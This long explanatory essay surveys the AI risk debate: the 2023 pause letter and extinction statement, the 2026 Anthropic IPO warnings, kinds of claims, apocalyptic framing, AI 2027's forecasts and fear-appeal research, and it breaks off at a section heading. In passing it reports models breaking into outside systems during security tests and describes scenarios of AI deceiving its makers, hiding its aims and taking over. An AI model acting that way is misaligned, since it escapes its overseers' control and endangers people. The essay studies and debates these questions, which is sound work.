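# How framing, movement culture and suspected motives shape the debate on AI risk

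## What is being argued about, and by whom

The debate on AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, and what companies and governments should do about it. It reached a wide public in 2023. From the start, people have also argued about the participants' choice of words, the communities they belong to, and what they stand to gain if others believe them.

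The central claim is that several companies are trying to build AI systems far more capable than any human, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems do what people want. On this view, if a system pursued some other aim, people might be unable to stop it or to take back control afterwards. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, said that building superintelligence with today's methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Others worry as much about people using AI as a weapon as about AI acting on its own.

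*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It includes a world where everybody lives but machines permanently make the decisions, but not an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. *Frontier models* are the most powerful general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those now behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In March 2023, the term meant GPT-4. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put his between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

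### The parties

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and online communities organised around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes MIRI, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. Many of its ideas took shape on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has taken a special interest in threats to humanity's survival. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the history of these ideas and adds that it "does not make them wrong".

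People in the movement disagree about dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, in 2027. Most of his colleagues still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years off than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Members of the movement tend to want AI development slowed down, and some want part of it banned. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

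The leaders of the AI companies warn about the technology they are building. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders in a letter that they had started the company largely "to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", as quoted in People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, urged the whole industry to slow down in September 2026. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It is unclear whether a company with competitors can keep such a promise, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may improve faster than its safety measures.

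AI ethics critics, the scholars and campaigners who put present harms first and distrust talk of extinction, oppose both camps. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this case briefly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and the use of software to cheat workers of wages. They argue that companies' talk of apocalypse draws regulators' attention away from such harms. This is the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to the harms AI does today.

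Hanna and Bender also wrote, in early 2024, that language models cannot reason and are in effect giant Magic 8 Balls. That claim has held up poorly, since Mother Jones describes the frontier models of late 2026 as superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. But most of their case still stands, because a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful however good the software is at mathematics. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar case that doesn't depend on models being unable to reason. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports her objection that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete dangers, such as using unreliable models in nuclear operations, call for rigorous testing.

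The optimists who want faster development think the danger from AI is small, or smaller than the danger of coming second in the race to develop it. President Trump stresses that America must beat China. He has signed orders to limit regulation by the states, and he prefers a voluntary scheme to a binding rule for the industry. Under that scheme, intelligence agencies would screen frontier models before release. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, loosely represents the technical side of this camp. He considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

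Most ethics critics share LeCun's worry about centralised control, though they want more regulation and many optimists want less. Both camps also warn of *regulatory capture*, arguing that frightening politicians with doomsday will produce rules that suit the largest companies and shut out smaller rivals. The camps overlap in other ways too. Paul Christiano, one of the movement's best-known researchers, sits on OpenAI's board, and he said in a personal capacity this autumn that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with mass deaths, or of the government's overthrow, within six months.

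### The two statements of 2023

In late March 2023 an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and universal, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a set of answers to critics, stressed that the letter had not asked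 for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

People remembered the letter's language. It asked readers four questions, first about propaganda and lost jobs, then about whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and finally about whether to risk losing control of civilisation. To support its opening claim, that AI of this kind posed profound risks, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

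On 31 March the four replied in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals, some of which they had made themselves. They blamed longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds also does harm, because it exaggerates what the machines can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose training data and model designs, and a say for the people AI already hurts, from gig workers to artists.

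Their reply overstates one claim. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among which they named synthetic media and concentrated power, but the letter had mentioned both briefly. The complaint that it gave ongoing harms too little emphasis is much stronger than the complaint that it left them out.

An accusation about motives also appeared in the first week. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter asserted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk's foundation was a major donor. She also raised an objection unrelated to motives, that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

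Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The last three ran laboratories that the March letter had asked to stop training AI systems. No leader from Meta signed the statement.

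The sentence gives no date or probability, doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and proposes no remedy beyond "priority", which is presumably why so many people could sign it. Its organisers had a limited purpose. They wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on LessWrong, that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can voice in public without ridicule. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said at the time that misinformation and malicious use needed attention too. Hanna and Bender still regarded the executives' signatures as posturing.

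### Why the quarrel sharpened in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from staff at companies that were preparing to sell shares. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. That same week Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would phrase this for investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus of 26 October had a 69,800-word risk section, which included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests, though the company had found no sign that they were pursuing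 goals beyond their assigned tasks. Such an incident is evidence for the warnings and also fairly good advertising for the models. On 19 November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially in June but postponed its listing, and in December it was aiming for 2027.

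Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who predict extinction are really telling the world that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) made much the same argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which Zeteo paired with a warning from the AI researcher Nate Soares.

Meanwhile, the technical argument moved to whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models helped. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Later that month, OpenAI published richer data about itself and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Mother Jones reports that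 people on both sides wanted better evidence, including Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is on the alarmed side.

### Four kinds of claim

People in this dispute often answer one kind of claim with another, so the table names each kind and gives an example from the events above.

| Kind | What it is about | Example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | What an AI system can do, now or by a given date | AI help has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic (METR) | Tests, audits, access to the raw data |
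| Risk claim | How likely and how bad the harm would be | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity (Amodei, in Nolan) | Capabilities, and arguments about control, misuse and defences |
| Motive claim | Why someone makes a capability or risk claim | Insiders predict extinction to attract investment (Seymour, in Jacobin) | What speakers gain or lose, and what they said before they had anything to sell |
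| Policy demand | What someone ought to do | Stop training for six months (Future of Life Institute) | The risk, the cost of the measure, and whether rivals would comply |

People who agree on one question may disagree on another. The pause letter and *Stochastic Parrots* disagreed sharply about risk, yet both called for watermarks on synthetic media. Altman and Bengio signed the same statement about extinction while Altman was running a frontier AI company and Bengio was asking such companies to pause.

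Opinion pages in 2026 were full of sentences like "They say it could kill us because they want to sell it." That sentence contains at least five claims, one of them unstated.

1. They say it could kill us. This is a matter of record, and for Amodei it is true.
2. It could kill us. This is the risk claim, resting on a capability claim about what "it" can do or soon will. The sentence mentions the risk without affirming or denying it.
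3. They want to sell it. True of Anthropic, plainly. It is no use against Scher, whose employer has no chatbot to sell, so a good deal depends on who "they" are.
4. The wish to sell is the reason for the warning. This is the motive claim proper, and it does not follow from the first and third statements. Someone can want to sell a product and warn about it because he believes the warning.
5. So it will not kill us. Nobody has said this, but many listeners hear it.

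Even if the fourth statement is true and the warnings are pure salesmanship, the danger may be real. Smoke alarm sellers have a motive to talk about house fires, but house fires still happen. And if everyone who gives the warning means it, they may still be mistaken about the technology. Coxon insisted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." If he is right, Seymour's claim about motives is false, but that doesn't show whether the claim about risk is true.

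In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) grants that the risks can be real and argues only that warnings about them help to sell AI, "intentional or not". His claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could hold even if everyone who gives them is honest.

Motives matter when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Readers of METR's report cannot see the redacted data, so they have reason to ask what Anthropic gains by withholding it and how far METR can press a company whose cooperation it needs. These questions would matter less if Anthropic released more of the data. METR takes no money from the AI laboratories, though one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

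Campaigners tend to mix different kinds of argument. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, moves within a few lines from the lack of evidence for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, to the failure of past predictions, and then to "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Jones made the first point, a claim about capability, on 8 October. Four weeks later METR published some evidence of AI accelerating AI research, with the crucial part redacted, and OpenAI then reported a much weaker effect at its own laboratories. Those measurements are relevant to Jones's capability claim whether or not either company has shares to sell.

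## What makes a warning about AI apocalyptic

Jones's point about failed predictions is part of a wider complaint that people who warn about AI sound like prophets of the end times. Yann LeCun made this complaint in 2023, in a remark quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (2023): "AI doomism is quickly becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion." He has a point about the resemblance, but how strong it is, and whether it counts against a given warning, depends on which apocalyptic features that warning has.

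Apocalyptic framing presents AI as leading soon to a final catastrophe or a final deliverance, with little in between. It has five elements. The end is close enough to put a date on. A single turning point divides history in two. Everything is at stake, and nobody escapes the outcome. Only a few people understand what is coming. There is also a promise of a repaired world for those who survive. A warning can have only some of these elements.

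### The promise came first

Well before ChatGPT, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about robotics. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists them as alienation within the world, longing for a new, heavenly world, and a change in human beings that would let them live there in purified bodies.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares these ideas with religious apocalypticism in detail, mostly using books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their complaint about the present world is that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Their heaven is cyberspace, where human minds would live forever as software and machines would simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back. They expect evolution and the exponential growth of computing, rather than God's plan,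 to bring this about inevitably and soon. Almost all of the writers the paper discusses reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

The writers Geraci first called apocalyptic were optimists, and he left open whether they were right. He thought their promises mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and give people reasons to fund robotics. He contrasted them with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas let people treat a robot as a partner, or even as something with a place in a sacred order, without expecting a machine paradise at the end of history. The contrast is decent evidence that religious background affects which stories about machines people find natural, but it isn't evidence about what the machines will do.

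Later scholars have extended the comparison to AI as a whole. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, one that awaits a transformation of the world, because its ultimate goal of matching human intelligence "always seems to be in the future". That description fits the loosely defined term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) fairly well, but it fits less well the narrower milestones that forecasters now write down in advance, some of which have been reached. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Beth Singler, begins with the more modest observation that ideas about destiny and the end of the world are older than computers, and that people draw on them when they try to explain what AI means.

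Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds that Moravec's and Kurzweil's dream is still current. In that dream, the world is broken, the body is bound to die and the mind is trapped in matter, but technology will fix all of it. The essay, published by the Social Science Research Council, also outlines the gloomy version, in which a superintelligence outwits people by deception, force or persuasion and destroys them. Technology is central to both stories. Sam Altman expressed both the hope and the fear when he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps "the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history", as quoted in Techdirt.

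Some accounts of existential risk have no turning point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two of them, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which no machine seizes power. Instead, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, or smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that every feedback in these accounts makes matters worse and nobody organises to stop the decline. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. These accounts therefore keep Geraci's preordained end, even without a turning point.

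### Three texts compared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" is artificial superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. They argue roughly as follows. Engineers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, so nobody designs or fully understands the result. Such a system will end up with aims its makers did not intend. If it is far more capable than people, it will pursue those aims with the matter and energy that people need to live. Nobody gets a second attempt, because the first failure kills those who would have learned from it. They conclude that governments should ban such systems by treaty.

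The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an "if" but no date and no "probably", and Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally. They distinguish hard calls about the future, such as when superintelligence will arrive and how it would win, from easy calls, and they consider it an easy call that everyone would die if anyone built it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, commits to a detailed story. The AI systems of a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over its coding and then its research during 2027, until they are superintelligent. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the machines kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, people regain control in time and enter an age of plenty. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the "race" ending first, then added the second because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. They describe the story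 as their best guess and as only one of many possible futures, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. Eli Lifland, one of the five co-authors, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is a convenient example of optimist writing because he wrote much of it as a creed, in sentences that begin "We believe".

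| Element | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *AI 2027* | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near date | None | 2027, the single most likely year when the authors published | None, though "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff" |
| Single turning point | The moment anyone builds superintelligence | AI automates AI research, and a few people then choose whether to slow down | None; growth feeds on itself |
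| Total stakes | Everyone dies | Near-extinction in one ending | Slowing AI down costs lives and is "a form of murder" |
| A few who understand | Partly; the authors appeal to ordinary voters | Company insiders and some officials | Yes, with a list of "patron saints" |
| Deliverance | Hardly any; a ban buys time | The "slowdown" ending | Abundance for everyone |

Only *AI 2027* has all five elements. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose title sounds the most like a sermon, leave out the date and nearly all of the paradise. Andreessen leaves out the single break in history but includes saints. A critic who dismisses texts for sounding religious would have to dismiss Andreessen's along with the other two, which few people who complain about doomsday cults seem keen to do.

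*AI 2027* gives a near date, which is typical of prophecy, but without that date no one could check its predictions.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Every step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. For example, a scenario might need five things to happen: companies automate AI research, the resulting system far surpasses people, its aims are wrong, nobody notices in time, and it takes control. If each step has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it probably will not happen even though each step is likely.

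People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one, even when the detailed scenario includes the simpler one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with participants who included professional forecasters. Some forecasters judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The forecasters gave the second scenario the higher probability, although it cannot happen without the first. The invasion supplied a cause, and an event with a cause is easier to picture.

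A scenario's details are even more persuasive when its author has a good record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an account of the years up to 2026. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the later scenario, a reader who missed the 2021 account's publication date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history. That is a good reason to listen to him, but the probability of the later scenario is still the product of the probabilities of its steps.

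But the multiplication is easy to misuse. The 33% is the chance of one particular route. If two other routes led to the same disaster, each just as likely and all three independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%. The true figure would be lower, because the routes would probably all depend on somebody building superintelligence. Whoever writes the list also chooses the number of steps, so a sceptic can get a lower figure by splitting the same story into more of them. Ten steps at 80%, for example, come to about 11%. The calculation is only worth doing if each step is a real point at which events could go differently, and if each estimate takes account of the steps before it.

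Plenty of readers presumably took the title of *AI 2027* for a plain forecast. In November 2025, seven months after publication, *AI 2027* gained a note "to prevent misunderstandings". It explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI in the underlying forecasts, while the medians, the dates by which AGI was thought as likely as not, were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later years. One co-author, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had thought it about 80% likely that events would go more slowly.

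### How the dates have held up

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that, overall, quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story, and it judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
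| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The plot depends most on the prediction that AI will speed up AI research, and the authors concluded that they had overestimated this effect from the start. They estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story. In their section on what to watch next, they cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

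The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the criteria were loose. One reader asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, and how often "frequently" was. Still, the authors reported a lower number than they could have. The mean over individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged over categories instead. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the corrected curve, and 0.66 times the pace predicted by the erroneous one.

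At 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in the summer, and by August it put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved a good deal in the meantime. In January 2025 his median for AGI was 2027, and by that August it was around the end of 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for a narrower milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By November he was back to 2027, and Mother Jones reports that he wrote, "I am scared,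 sad, and angry."

Prophets also move their dates, usually to a later one after the day has passed, but Kokotajlo has moved his in both directions and published his reasons. In April these included newly tested models and a faster trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. His impression is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check a trend.

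Some outsiders also doubt the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's Substack, compares these forecasts with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies. The essay treats the forecasters as honest people who built their models before such data existed. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR reported the doubled pace of progress. The August grade and Naam's criticism are compatible because they rest on different evidence: the grade partly on revenue, valuations and test scores, and the criticism on messy work inside two companies. The messy work seems to be better evidence for judging a forecast that AI will automate its own research.

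Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is deeply worried about AI, puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He argues that a plan that only works if the crucial events happen in 2027 is as bad as one that only works if they happen later.

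The grades so far cover only the opening chapters, not the part where the machines deceive their makers and take over. A good score on revenue is little evidence that this later part will come true.

### The quarrel over blunt language

The main argument for saying "everyone dies" is candour. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it, and if they told a senator that advanced AI "poses significant challenges", they would give him a false idea of what they think. But this argument applies only to people who are nearly certain. Amodei, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, would mislead the same senator by saying "everyone dies".

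Mild words can also hide the stakes from people who have to make decisions. A minister who hears about "societal-scale risks" may picture a bad year for the labour market. Ajeya Cotra of METR is more explicit. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that the AI systems that follow an intelligence explosion could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". But a warning can be specific without being absolute. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommended that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group wanted to work the plan out step by step, without relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

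Critics reply that absolute claims are hard to refute. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that the post could score benchmarks and revenue but not alignment, meaning whether an AI system really has the aims its makers intended. The reader wrote that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes properly wrong. Good behaviour doesn't settle the question, because a system hiding its aims would also behave well. Defenders can answer that the reassuring claim is equally hard to check, and that anyone can check dated forecasts of the steps leading to disaster. The second answer works for *AI 2027* but is much weaker for a book without dates.

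Another worry is fatalism. People who believe that the end is certain may stop trying to prevent it, or may race to build the AI themselves. Jedlička draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before any superintelligence exists, and calls this a "social singularity". People who warn of catastrophe answer that their warnings are conditional, because a ban or a treaty could prevent it. How alarming messages affect audiences is a question for experiments. Frightened people also organise, though, and a warning that leads them to prevent a disaster will look wrong afterwards.

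The most serious charge against apocalyptic warnings is that they justify unlimited measures by claiming unlimited stakes. In *TIME* in March 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, called this "explicitly advocating violent solutions". Yudkowsky replies that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, much as they threaten force over illicit nuclear programmes, and that he opposes violence by private people. State enforcement does differ from private violence, but the reasoning has the same structure in both cases. If one outcome is infinitely bad, any harm done to prevent it looks acceptable, including nuclear war, unless someone asks how probable the outcome is and how much the measure would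 reduce that probability. Some readers of *AI 2027* have argued online about whether people who believe it should turn to violence, while others found the idea absurd.

Weiss-Blatt's article is a good example of the technopanic critique, the argument that alarm about AI repeats earlier moral panics about new technology and that newspapers amplify the alarm. She fairly complains that the 2023 pause letter offered little evidence. In the same article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer makes another fair complaint, that people who want to stop AI seldom discuss the downsides of stopping it.

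Her definition of a "doomer" is weaker. Its first criterion is "making up fake scenarios", so anyone who applies the label has already decided that the risk claim is false. She quotes the writer Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that lightning and collisions with deer were far likelier to kill him than AI. That is surely correct as a count of past deaths, but it would have been just as correct about nuclear weapons in 1944. She also predicted that doomers would never admit to being wrong, because "doomsday cultists don't question their own predictions". *AI 2027*, which came later, published a list of its predictions with the misses marked.

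### Earlier warnings that sounded like this

The comparison with religion is persuasive because predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record. The American preacher William Miller led his followers to expect Christ's return by October 1844, and when nothing happened his movement broke up. To use this record against warnings about AI, though, a critic would also have to show that warnings about worldly dangers turn out false more often when people put them in apocalyptic terms.

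Tone has been a poor guide to whether famous warnings were right. Rachel Carson opened *Silent Spring* (1962) with a fable about a town whose birds had all vanished. Researchers later confirmed that the pesticide DDT was thinning the eggshells of birds of prey, and the United States banned most uses of it in 1972, though her fears about human cancer have held up less well. Paul Ehrlich used a similar tone in *The Population Bomb* (1968), but his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s was badly wrong. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in a dry 1974 scientific paper that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. They were right, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

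Other cases are harder to judge. Warnings about the millennium bug had a date, a turning point and predictions of collapse, but 1 January 2000 passed with minor faults. People still argue about how much of that was due to the programmers who spent years fixing the software. The closest precedent for today's warnings may be the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 about hydrogen bombs. In apocalyptic language, it offered humanity "a new Paradise" if it renounced war and the risk of "universal death" if it did not. There has been no nuclear war since, but hardly anyone concludes from this, or from the manifesto's style, that the bombs were harmless.

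To judge a warning by its apocalyptic language, a critic needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that language if the warning is true divided by its probability if the warning is false. If people use apocalyptic language about as readily when a great danger is real as when it is imaginary, the ratio is close to 1 and the language is almost no evidence either way. A handful of well-known cases, remembered because they were dramatic, can't establish the ratio. But they make it hard to believe that it is near zero, as it would have to be for apocalyptic language alone to refute a warning.

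Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list of such predictions can only contain failures and open cases, however large the danger is. But people are still here to check the predictions with near dates, and most of those have failed, which is a fair reason to discount Kokotajlo's 2027 date somewhat before looking at his evidence.

In the second half of his remark, LeCun wrote that the prophecies concern "an omnipotent entity that doesn't actually exist". This is a claim about machines, not religion. It was true in 2023, and Yudkowsky would have agreed, because his argument is about what would happen if somebody built one.

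## What alarming messages do to public opinion

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether they persuade people to quit smoking, drive sober or get vaccinated. A *fear appeal* describes a danger and recommends a way to avert it. The best-known account of how people respond is the extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) applies to students deciding whether to get the HPV vaccine. According to this model, people who take a threat seriously then consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. They tend to address the danger if they believe both, and otherwise tend to manage their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

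On this theory, the worst warning about AI would terrify people and leave them thinking that nobody could do anything about the danger. Critics of apocalyptic language worry about this kind of fatalism.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, a modest shift that put the average person who saw one further along than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that the action would work or that they could manage it, and 0.21 when it didn't. The paper found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. High fear worked about as well as moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, though the margin of error was wide.

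*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found a similar average effect of 0.31, but this is not really independent confirmation, because most of its data came from the earlier collection. It also separated the two kinds of reassurance. Messages saying that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people they were capable of the action had no detectable additional effect.

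Some researchers doubt that fear appeals work except in rare cases, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a decades-long dispute. The University of Waterloo course page *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 result with a 2013 analysis of six studies, in which threat had an effect only when people also felt able to act. That analysis was very small, but its studies measured behaviour, which is harder to change than attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found only one that had checked whether people actually got vaccinated, and in that one the frightening material made no difference.

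The effect of 0.3 probably doesn't carry over very far to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social topics, which are the closest to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.14 in samples of the general population and 0.34 among university students, though the margins of error overlap. Most of the recommended actions were also things a person can do alone, such as booking a breast scan. Someone frightened of superintelligence can write to a legislator, but the result depends on whether the legislator votes for a treaty and whether other countries sign it. An effect of 0.05 to 0.15 seems a more sensible expectation for AI, although this is partly guesswork.

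The theory's central idea seems to hold for AI. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk with a control. The fearful appeal raised people's estimates of the risk the most, but the hopeful one raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, though, so the best tone may depend on which policy a campaigner wants.

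### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

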